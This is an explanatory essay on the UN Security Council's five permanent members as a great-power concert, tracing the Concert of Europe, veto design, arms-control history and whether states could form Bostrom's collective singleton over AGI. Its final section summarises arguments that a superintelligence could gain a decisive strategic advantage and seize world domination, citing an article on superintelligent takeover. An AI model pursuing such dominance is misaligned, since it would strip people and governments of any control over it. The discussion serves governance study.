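# The UN Security Council's five permanent members as a great-power concert, and the idea of a collective singleton over AGI

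## From the Concert of Europe to the five permanent members, 1814 to 1945

The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, known as the P5, are China, France, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Each can veto any non-procedural Council decision by voting against it. The P5 come closer than any other body to a directorate, a small group of great powers that jointly makes and enforces rules for everyone else. Some writers want a directorate of states to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do. A strong enough directorate would be a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. How far does the record of the P5 support such a plan?

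The P5 descend from two earlier designs for keeping order among states, the Concert of Europe and the "Four Policemen". The victors over Napoleon began setting up the Concert in 1814. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed the Four Policemen to the Soviet leadership in 1942 and 1943.

### The Concert of Europe

After more than twenty years of war with revolutionary and Napoleonic France, Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia agreed to manage the continent together. Political scientists now call any such arrangement a great-power concert, a practice in which the strongest states consult regularly, settle disputes among themselves and avoid acting alone. Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a mode of ordering in world politics*, adds that a concert operates under anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states, and that its members still compete. A concert therefore falls well short of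 a singleton. The European powers, however, often behaved as a directorate towards small states.

Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, finds four principles in the treaties. The first is that the great powers held a special rank. In a secret clause of the First Treaty of Paris, in May 1814, the four victors reserved to themselves the right to settle the balance of power in Europe. Before then, diplomats had not recognised "great powers" as a separate class of state. The second principle, which Lascurettes considers the most important, is that the powers would change the territorial order only together. At Chaumont in March 1814 they had already promised to make peace with France as a single party and to keep their alliance for at least twenty years, an unprecedented commitment. The third is that they would meet regularly. Under the Quadruple Alliance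 of November 1815, the sovereigns or their ministers would confer at fixed periods, and in 1818 they admitted defeated France to the group. The fourth, which is harder to find in the texts, is that the powers favoured conservative, non-revolutionary governments and gave the system's protection most readily to them.

The Concert had no secretariat, no voting rule and almost no written procedure. Lascurettes lists 26 meetings, from the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15 to a London conference on the Balkans in 1912–13. Rulers or foreign ministers attended fewer than ten of them, and ambassadors handled the rest. The list includes failures. The Austrian foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, proposed a meeting in Vienna for 1839, but it fell apart. Diplomats drafted a compromise there in 1853 that did not stop the Crimean War. In 1864 Prussia and Austria refused any negotiated settlement of their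 quarrel with Denmark.

Even so, the results compare well with those of the centuries before and after. No European state ceased to exist between 1815 and 1859. Borders hardly changed before 1853, and the Crimean War was the only conflict between 1815 and 1914 that involved most of the great powers. Starting the count in 1815 makes the record look slightly better than it was, because it leaves out Genoa, Venice and Poland, which the powers had declined to restore at Vienna.

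The principle about regimes caused the first serious break. Revolutions broke out in Spain and Naples in 1820, and Austria, Prussia and Russia demanded a congress to organise a response. The British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, stayed away. At Troppau the three eastern courts declared that a state which had changed its government by revolution, and so threatened others, would drop out of the European alliance, and that the powers would bring it back by force if necessary. Castlereagh accepted that a power might intervene in its own sphere against a particular danger, but he refused to make a general right to suppress revolutions the basis of the alliance. Austria still invaded Naples the next year and restored the old regime. Lascurettes suggests that Castlereagh and Metternich had each believed since 1815 that his own reading of the treaties had prevailed. The vague wording had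 allowed both to sign and had hidden their disagreement for five years.

The Concert survived the quarrel because its members mostly agreed to leave the subject alone. They went on to settle Belgian independence in the 1830s and to close the Turkish straits to warships in 1841. According to Lascurettes, the revolutions of 1848 ended the Concert by bringing in leaders who had no experience of the system and had to answer to their publics. The Crimean War followed in 1853, and at its end Britain and France imposed terms on Russia that broke the Concert's unwritten rule against humiliating a great power. Conferences continued until 1913 and resolved a fair number of disputes, though seldom the ones that mattered most to the participants.

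Realists, who explain international relations mainly by power and national interest, doubt that the Concert changed much. Some deny that it existed, and others think it was an ordinary balance of power described in elevated language. Lascurettes answers with the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen's argument that if the statesmen had trusted the new map to keep the peace, they would have had no reason to renew their alliance in November 1815 and write consultation into it. This is good evidence of what they intended but weaker evidence of what kept the peace, because exhaustion and a territorial settlement that suited Britain and Russia, the two strongest states, could also have produced quiet decades. The powers also divided Europe and its edges into spheres of influence that roughly matched their military strength, much as a realist would predict. Particular cases are stronger evidence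 that the Concert mattered. Russia repeatedly held back from exploiting Ottoman weakness at its partners' urging, and Britain accepted a neutral Netherlands that it could have made a satellite. Humphreys warns those looking for precedents that people usually study the Concert because they already find something in it to admire.

### The Four Policemen

President Woodrow Wilson intended the League of Nations, founded in 1920, as the opposite of the Vienna system. Every state represented at a meeting could block a decision, except on procedural and a few other questions. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts as many as 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. After the League failed to stop Japan in Manchuria and Italy in Ethiopia, Roosevelt and the British returned to the older model. Charles Webster, a historian of the Concert,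 was one of the two leading British planners of the United Nations, according to *Research note on the UN Charter*, van der Merwe and Hadshar's study for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

Roosevelt's early version went further than anything the Concert had attempted. According to the Soviet account of Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov's visit to Washington in May and June 1942, Roosevelt described a police force made up of troops from the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and probably China, if China could establish a central government. Every other country would have to disarm, including France and Poland as well as Germany, Italy and Japan. The communiqué that the White House (1942) released on 11 June, worded largely by Molotov, neither confirms nor contradicts this account, since it mentions only a discussion of post-war peace and security and "the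 unity of their views". Under-Secretary of State Sumner Welles had already presented a milder version in public. According to the newspaper report *Allies’ Policy After War*, he promised at Arlington cemetery that the victors would disarm nations that might threaten aggression and would maintain an international police power. This would have covered Germany and Japan, but it is hard to see how it could have covered Poland.

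On 29 November 1943, at the Tehran conference, Roosevelt set out a fuller scheme to Stalin. As the American interpreter, Charles Bohlen, in *Bohlen Minutes*, recorded it, there would be three bodies:

- An assembly of some 35 members of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves, would meet periodically in different places, discuss, and make recommendations.
- An executive committee of ten would handle non-military questions such as food, health and economics. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and China would sit on it with two more European states, one South American, one Near Eastern and one Far Eastern state, and one British dominion.
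- The Four Policemen, the same four powers by themselves, would deal at once with any threat to the peace.

For a small threat, such as one arising from a revolution in a small country, Roosevelt proposed a quarantine in which the four would close the country's frontiers and impose embargoes. For a large threat, they would send an ultimatum and, if the country refused it, bombard and perhaps invade. He gave Ethiopia as an example. In 1935 he had begged France to close the Suez Canal to the Italian army, but France referred the matter to the League, which argued and did nothing. Four policemen could have closed the canal. But Roosevelt's proposal also made revolution in a small country a matter for great-power policing, which is close to the general right that Castlereagh had rejected in 1820.

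Stalin said that the small nations of Europe would dislike the arrangement, and that a European state would probably resent China's having the right to act against it. He did not expect China to be very powerful after the war, and he suggested separate committees for Europe and the Far East. Roosevelt conceded that China was weak, but said he was thinking further ahead and preferred to have a nation of 400 million people as a friend. Stalin also thought the scheme too weak to contain Germany, and wanted the right to occupy strong points in or around Germany and Japan, to which Roosevelt fully agreed.

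When Stalin asked whether the executive committee could bind the nations of the world, Roosevelt answered "yes and no", because he did not believe Congress would accept such a body's decisions as binding. He also doubted that Congress would let the United States join a purely European committee that might force it to send troops to Europe. Stalin pointed out that the Four Policemen might require American troops as well. Roosevelt replied that he had envisaged sending only planes and ships, and that Britain and the Soviet Union would have to supply the armies. Bohlen's minutes do not record any discussion of how the four would vote, or of what would happen if the threat came from one of them.

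### Dumbarton Oaks, Yalta and San Francisco

Most of the negotiation over the next eighteen months concerned that last gap. A State Department plan of 29 December 1943 gave the permanent members a veto in some form over disputes and the use of force, but required any party to a dispute to abstain. The Soviet government rejected the abstention. The political leaders of all four powers wanted a veto in nearly all cases, and James uses this to correct the common story that Stalin forced it on reluctant Americans. They disagreed over whether a great power could vote on a dispute to which it was a party. Washington and London could give up that vote with little risk because they expected to have plenty of friends on the Council, while Moscow expected to have none.

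The four powers' diplomats drafted the outline of the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944. The Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, again refused any duty to abstain, and the published proposals left the voting procedure open. American resolve was already softening, and in January 1945 Roosevelt said he was worrying about what would happen if the Council took up a controversy between the United States and Mexico and the United States had no vote. At Yalta in February, the Americans and British offered to apply the duty to abstain only to votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes, not to votes on force. Molotov accepted the next day.

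Some fifty delegations met in San Francisco from April to June 1945. By then, van der Merwe and Hadshar note, the great powers had settled nearly all of the Charter. The smaller states still attacked the veto. Herbert Evatt of Australia would accept it in a "shooting-match", where the big powers would carry the burden, but objected to it in a "talking match". On 1 June Molotov announced that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. The American envoy Harry Hopkins, visiting Moscow, persuaded Stalin to drop this demand, but the great powers conceded nothing more. Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation tore up a copy of the draft in front of the delegates to show them that defeating the veto would destroy the Charter. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 states abstaining.

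### The voting rule

Under Article 27 of the Charter, each member of the Council has one vote. Decisions originally needed seven votes from the eleven members, and on all but procedural matters these had to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". When the Council grew to fifteen in 1965, the threshold for both kinds of decision rose to nine. "Concurring" has come to mean only that no permanent member votes against, so neither abstention nor absence blocks a decision. In 1950, for example, the Council passed its first Korean War resolutions while the Soviet Union was boycotting it.

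A party to a dispute, permanent member or not, must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. This duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and military action, so a permanent member can veto the use of force against itself. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, the veto applies to that decision too, as the sponsoring powers stated in June 1945 in reply to a questionnaire from the smaller states.

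Article 108 makes these arrangements hard to change. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly, where every member state sits, and then ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones. Each of the five can therefore block any amendment that would remove its veto. States have adopted only five amendments, all to make room for a larger membership, and a general review conference planned for 1955 never met.

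The five also need votes from elected members to pass a resolution, even when they all agree, whereas Roosevelt's policemen would have needed no other country's consent. The five needed two of the six elected members in 1945, and since 1965 they have needed four of the ten.

Van der Merwe and Hadshar judge the veto "likely close to inevitable" and France's seat "highly contingent". Congress insisted on a veto, and the Soviet Union would have demanded whatever the United States had. The planners also still expected the Council to command serious armed forces, which made a safeguard seem more necessary. France's seat, by contrast, had to be argued for. Their note rests on 20 hours of research, and no specialist has reviewed it. James reaches much the same conclusion, despite describing the vetoes as "evitable" in the title. In James's account, the conference could have produced four permanent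 members, or six with Brazil, but there would have been no United Nations without vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Both works rely heavily on one book, Stephen Schlesinger's *Act of Creation*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. They differ on why Britain wanted France included. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think it was to balance American influence within the Western bloc, while James points to the Soviet Union and to the value of having a second colonial empire on the Council.

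### What the five inherited

The five permanent members inherited their rank from the Concert, along with the understanding that great powers do not coerce one another through the common institution. In the Concert this understanding was only a custom, and the powers could set it aside. When Prussia wanted Saxony at Vienna in 1814–15, the other powers pressed it until it gave way. Lascurettes argues that a formal Prussian veto would have upended the Congress, and that even if the Concert had survived, it would have deadlocked by 1820 over intervention against revolutions. The UN Charter turned the custom into a legal right and fixed the permanent membership. The Concert had admitted France three years after Waterloo and later absorbed a unified Germany and Italy without any formal amendment, whereas adding a permanent member to the Council requires the consent of all five existing ones. The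 Concert's preference for conservative regimes did not carry over, and no article of the Charter makes a permanent seat depend on a form of government.

Roosevelt's Four Policemen plan supplied four of the Council's five permanent members and its range of measures, from embargo to bombardment. The Council also received the power to make decisions binding on every member state, which Roosevelt had thought Congress would refuse. Washington accepted this because the veto meant the Council could never bind the United States against its will. The Charter dropped the plan to disarm all other countries. The other members keep their armies and must make forces available when the Council asks. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the five powers' chiefs of staff, was to direct those forces, but by 1948 it had effectively ceased to function.

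## How the five have used their power, 1946 to 2026

The Council has no forces of its own, so it has depended on member states to volunteer troops and enforce sanctions. Any of the five can veto a resolution asking them to do so.

### The veto count

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), on the handbook site The Procedure of the UN Security Council, counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026.

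| Member | 1946–1989 | 1990 to 7 April 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All five | 232 | 88 | 320 |

Russia and China each cast one more veto in September 2026, and Russia cast another in October, which brings the total to 323. The count excludes two vetoes that the Soviet Union and the United States acknowledged only unofficially, both from private meetings on choosing a Secretary-General.

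The Soviet Union's lead in vetoes is partly an artefact of repeated votes on UN membership. It cast 51 vetoes to keep countries out, mostly before 1962, in retaliation for what Moscow saw as a Western effort to exclude its allies. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, by Sievers and Daws, points out that some applicants reapplied several times and were vetoed each time. The United States did not need the veto while most UN members sided with the West. It cast its first in March 1970, after decolonisation had changed the membership, and has cast more than any other member since then, most often to protect Israel.

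Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes the 1990s as a decade of relative harmony, with only ten drafts vetoed. The five later disagreed more often, casting 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on ten of them. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in vetoing a draft that condemned the US invasion of Panama.

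Four of the five have vetoed draft resolutions about their own military operations, and these vetoes worked as the founders had intended. The official list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* table of vetoes, includes Soviet vetoes of drafts on Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and a US veto of a draft on Grenada in 1983. Britain and France vetoed two drafts on 30 October 1956, just before they attacked Egypt.

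The count of vetoes misses drafts that nobody tabled because a veto was certain. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without seeking the Council's authorization, because its members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it. A veto can also end an existing measure that needs regular renewal. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the UN mission in Western Sahara on terms that favoured Morocco, and the mission closed after 35 years, as Gaston recounts in *Beyond the Veto*.

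Other states have had little success in restraining the five's use of the veto. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate each veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. France has proposed that the five voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. According to Security Council Report, 107 states support the idea, but none of the other four permanent members does.

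### The Baruch Plan

The record on dangerous weapons is the most relevant to AGI, and it begins with an attempt to remove the veto. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a board under David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority for atomic energy. The authority would control uranium and other raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The board believed that inspectors alone could not reliably tell a peaceful programme from a military one. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

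Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties for violators. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Punishment would be swift and certain, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect a violator, though the veto would remain for everything else. The plan would formally have bound every state, but in practice it was aimed at the Soviet Union, the only rival likely to build a bomb soon. The United States would keep its own bombs until the controls were working.

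Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then negotiate controls, with the veto intact. Each side was asking the other to take the larger risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to a body with a Western majority and give up the veto, its one legal protection. The United States, under Gromyko's proposal, would have surrendered its atomic monopoly before anyone could check whether Moscow was building a bomb.

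On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Short accounts often report that a Soviet veto killed the Baruch Plan that month, but the commission decided by majority, and the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list of Security Council vetoes has none between 20 September 1946 and 25 March 1947. The Soviet veto came on 22 June 1948, when the Council considered the commission's third report, which had already declared the talks deadlocked. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

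The correct order of events matters for designing a directorate because Baruch's plan failed after he had won the vote. The plan required a treaty, and nobody could make the Soviet Union sign one. Removing the veto from the Charter would not have changed that. Even if the Soviet Union had signed, punishing it for a violation would have meant a war between great powers, with or without a vote.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They regard the period as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and proposals that would normally have looked naive were considered. According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they also argue that secrecy can damage deliberation inside governments and the trust needed for cooperation.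 In the essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei concludes more narrowly that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The next two decades fit that conclusion. In 1957 states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but owns no mines and commands no forces.

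### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly restricts countries other than the great powers, which Baruch had tried to bind. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it together. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline.

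| State | First nuclear test | Became a party to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | March 1970 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | March 1970 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1968 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1992 |
| China | October 1964 | March 1992 |

The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also the Security Council's five permanent members, though partly by accident. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb. In 1968 the government in Taipei still held China's seat, while the government in Beijing had the weapons, and the two lists matched only when Beijing took the seat in 1971. The five also did not create the treaty as a group. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed it in June 1968, and France and China did not join for more than twenty years.

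The treaty gave the nuclear powers something like a second veto, since an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state that is a party. It has also worked better than many people expected. Only nine states have the bomb now, while governments in the 1960s feared that dozens would build it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. American security guarantees probably kept some allies from building their own weapons, so the treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low. Still, the five have preserved an unequal rule for more than half a century without agreeing on much else, because each gained from it.

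### Iraq

Iraq is the clearest case of the five disarming another country. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 29 November the Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraqi troops had not left by 15 January. Four of the five voted for it and China abstained. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out in early 1991.

All five then voted for Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and to renounce nuclear weapons. A special UN commission and the IAEA would carry out inspections and destroy the banned weapons, and sanctions would continue until the Council decided otherwise. The inspectors found a secret uranium-enrichment programme that the IAEA's ordinary inspections had missed. Over the next few years they dismantled it and destroyed large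 stocks of chemical weapons.

The arrangement depended on conditions that did not last. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Soviet Union, which was close to collapse, wanted good relations with the West. Later in the decade, Russia, France and China began pressing to relax the sanctions. But lifting them required a new decision, which the United States and Britain could veto, so those two could keep the sanctions in place indefinitely. Lawyers call this a reverse veto. It kept pressure on Iraq after the five no longer agreed, but also gave Iraq less reason to think that cooperation would ever end the sanctions.

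The inspectors withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. In November 2002 all fifteen members of the Council voted to give Iraq a final chance to comply, but they did not agree on what would follow if it failed. In March 2003 the United States and Britain gave up seeking a further resolution, which France had said it would oppose, and invaded. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991. The inspections had worked better than Washington believed when it invaded.

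### Iran

From 2006 the five and Germany negotiated jointly with Iran over its nuclear programme. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions, and all five permanent members voted for each. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment and accept close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231.

The negotiators had to lift sanctions for Iran to gain anything from the deal, but Russia or China might veto new ones if Iran cheated. They therefore devised "snapback", which let any state in the deal report a serious breach to the Council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Russia and China thus gave up their power to shield Iran, at least on paper. Snapback was more modest than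 what Baruch had proposed, and every great power accepted it because the penalties would fall on Iran rather than on any of them.

President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. American forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That August, Britain, France and Germany began "snapback", the process for restoring UN sanctions. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and they returned on 27 September 2025. They include a freeze on Iranian assets abroad and a ban on arms deals (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*).

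Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran. Russia's delegation argued in a Council session that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, taking the whole subject off the Council's agenda (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Although the snapback procedure could restore a legal obligation, it could not make Russia and China enforce it.

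In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a war. A Russian draft resolution on the fighting failed in March, with four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions. A draft needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without the American vote against it, which Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) called a veto. On 7 April Russia and China vetoed a draft authorising action to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Interfax's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, called the draft a dangerous precedent for international law.

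On 17 September they also blocked another year for the UN experts who monitored the restored sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The snapback procedure had brought the panel back without a vote, but extending it required one, which any permanent member could veto. In the General Assembly's debate on the veto, China's delegate, Sun Lei, blamed the American withdrawal from the deal and two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The complaint has some force, because the five had agreed on a rule for Iran but no penalty for a permanent member that abandoned it.

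### Limits on the great powers themselves

Washington and Moscow accepted limits on their own nuclear weapons, but they negotiated them bilaterally. In Moscow in May 1972, they agreed to restrict missile defences and freeze the number of long-range missile launchers. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee paper that Congress published soon afterwards, recommended in its foreword studying the plan's failure to prepare for the next round of talks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles, and START I in 1991 cut long-range forces. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, counted under agreed rules.

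No outside body enforced these treaties. Each side checked the other by satellite and, from 1987, by inspection on the ground, and each could leave after giving notice. The treaties held because the two sides were roughly equal and each knew the other could resume building weapons. China, France and Britain accepted no comparable numerical limits.

Little of the system survives. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of violations, the intermediate-range treaty in 2019. Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the latest date its terms allowed.

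In a joint promise about their own conduct, the leaders of all five declared on 3 January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. They also called avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states one of their foremost responsibilities. On 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia vetoed the Council's draft resolution on the invasion on 25 February, and on 27 February President Putin put Russian nuclear forces on higher alert.

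Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not strictly breach the January promise, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. No two permanent members have fought each other openly since Beijing took China's seat in 1971. But mutual deterrence would explain that restraint about as well as any declaration, and deterrence did not protect Ukraine.

Article 109 of the Charter provided for a general conference to review these arrangements. If none had met by 1955, the proposal to hold one would go on the General Assembly's agenda that year. That November the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", and the Council agreed in December. The Soviet Union voted against but could not veto the decision, because Article 109 required only the votes of any seven Council members. The conference has never been held.

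### Is the Council a concert?

The political scientist David Bosco argued in 2014 that the Council has both a "governance" function, managing the world's conflicts, and a "concert" function, managing relations among the permanent members. Its record on governance is poor whenever the five disagree. As a concert, it has slowed crises that might have set them against each other, used ambiguous wording to give them a way out, and softened diplomatic humiliations. Bosco also presents data suggesting that serving together deepens the diplomatic links between the five, though the effect is hard to isolate because the membership has barely changed. He warns that many plans for reforming the Council would unintentionally weaken its concert function.

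Monteleone (2026) extends the argument to 2025 and finds that the Council adopts elements of a concert when confrontation among the great powers peaks, and adapts informally to keep relations stable. This is compatible with the rising number of vetoes, because powers that block each other's resolutions can still use the Council to signal what they will not accept. But it describes a much looser concert than the one of 1815, whose members were supposed to change the territorial order only by agreement. The United States in 2003 and Russia in 2022 both went to war without the agreement of all five.

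Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan see "grandstanding and paralysis" in the Council. Their Project Syndicate article *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era* proposes a separate standing group of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together have about 70% of the world's output and military spending. Senior envoys would work from a permanent headquarters and seek consensus without formal rules. Haass and Kupchan think such a group might have prevented or limited the wars in Yugoslavia and Syria, and might have prevented Russia's seizures of land in Georgia and Ukraine. That is hard to believe, because the United States and Russia were already meeting in the Council throughout those crises and wanted different things.

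Haass and Kupchan concede that their group would sacrifice representation and would have to treat illiberal governments as legitimate. It would also be much weaker than a directorate, because its members would only consult and would keep the right to act alone when they judged their vital interests to be at stake. The UN and other existing bodies would carry out its decisions, so the United States, Russia or China could still veto anything that needed the Council's authority, and so could Britain, which would have no seat in the concert.

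## Bostrom's singleton and whether several states could form one, 2005 to 2026

The members of a great-power concert keep the right to act alone, and a singleton would take it away from them. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. The top agency of such a world order would have two powers:

- It could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether from inside or outside.
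- It could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Under Bostrom's definition, a democratic world republic would qualify as a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten. If all advanced societies came to hold the same basic values, those values and their holders would together form an agency in the broad sense, and so would count too. A moral code could also qualify if it required its followers to favour one another and they could detect and punish violations, because outsiders would then gain by joining. But a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

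These cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a rush to colonise space that would burn up resources everyone could have shared. A singleton could also stop one state or group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else, and counter evolutionary pressures that were making life worse.

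The main danger is a bad singleton. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and its neighbours' success may inspire reform. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours, and better surveillance might make it permanent.

Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states and nation states to international organisations. The trend is real but uneven, since UN membership has grown from 51 states to 193 as empires and federations broke up.

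### Faster routes

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a quicker path to a singleton. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. One might emerge from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. The first superintelligence might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other power large enough to allow complete world domination. It could use that advantage to form a singleton.

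The United States did not try to form a singleton in the 1940s, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on the book, attributes this to human scruples that a dominant AI system might not share. Walker also imagines a digital Baruch Plan, in which the leading country persuades the others to give up their own AI in the name of global unity. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not need its rivals' consent, which Baruch failed to get from the Soviet Union.

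*Superintelligence* also considers unification by treaty in a world where several powers have superintelligent machines and none dominates the others. A treaty could help them avoid wars and arms races and divide the resources of space. This treaty would come after superintelligence, whereas states that wanted to control the building of AGI would have to agree before anyone had it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives another reason for strong global governance. Some future invention might make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless the world changed how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. One such invention would be a weapon that strongly rewarded whoever struck first. Every state would be better off if nobody used it, but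 each would fear waiting. An institution that could order all states to disarm, and inspect them as closely as necessary, would remove the problem. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of such weapons. In a race to build superintelligence, the leader might likewise have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless.

The institution would need only a narrow set of powers, such as preventing great-power wars and suppressing arms races. In theory, a single dominant superpower could do the job as well as a multilateral body. Bostrom doubts that states could safely wait until the danger appears to negotiate. Hold-outs and domestic opposition can delay a treaty for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of global governance and doesn't judge whether it would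 be desirable overall.

### When several states count as one agency

In a collective singleton, the top agency would be a group of states deciding under an agreed rule. The members would not have to think alike. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democracy, where many people pursue different goals. Pablo's test, in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, is that humanity must "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

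For a group of states, this means that disputes must end in a decision that the losers carry out or cannot resist. The United States meets this standard at home. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent federal troops to enforce school desegregation in Arkansas, which the governor opposed but the state could not veto.

The P5 partly meet Bostrom's first condition, which requires a singleton to prevent both internal and external threats to its supremacy. Their veto over Charter amendments protects their legal position. But the gravest threats to a directorate come from its own members, and the Council cannot use force against a permanent member that objects. Other states have also escaped the five's control by building nuclear weapons.

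The second condition is control over major features of the domain. The Council came closest to it in Iraq after the 1991 war, when it had the border with Kuwait marked out and took up to 30% of Iraq's oil revenue for a compensation fund. Both measures resemble Bostrom's examples, the allocation of territory and taxation. But the Council could not tax the United States or move China's borders.

The P5 can therefore act as a directorate over a weak country when they agree, but they are not a collective singleton. Removing an accused member's veto, as Baruch proposed, would not change that, because the member would keep its army and nuclear weapons. To become a singleton, the group would need joint control of the decisive technology, so that no member could defy a decision and win.

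### Five vetoes and two

Each extra veto can make agreement less likely. If each member of a group accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others, two members both accept it with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and five all accept it with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The chance of passing ten such proposals in a row is about 12% with two members and about 0.5% with five.

Real governments do not decide independently. Russia and China often veto the same draft, and Britain and France share many American interests. If each bloc always voted together, the five vetoes would work like two, and the chance of agreement would return to 81%. Sponsors also consult before a vote and rewrite or drop drafts that would fail. The figure of 0.9 also varies by subject, and it falls to nearly zero when a proposal is aimed at a member or its close ally.

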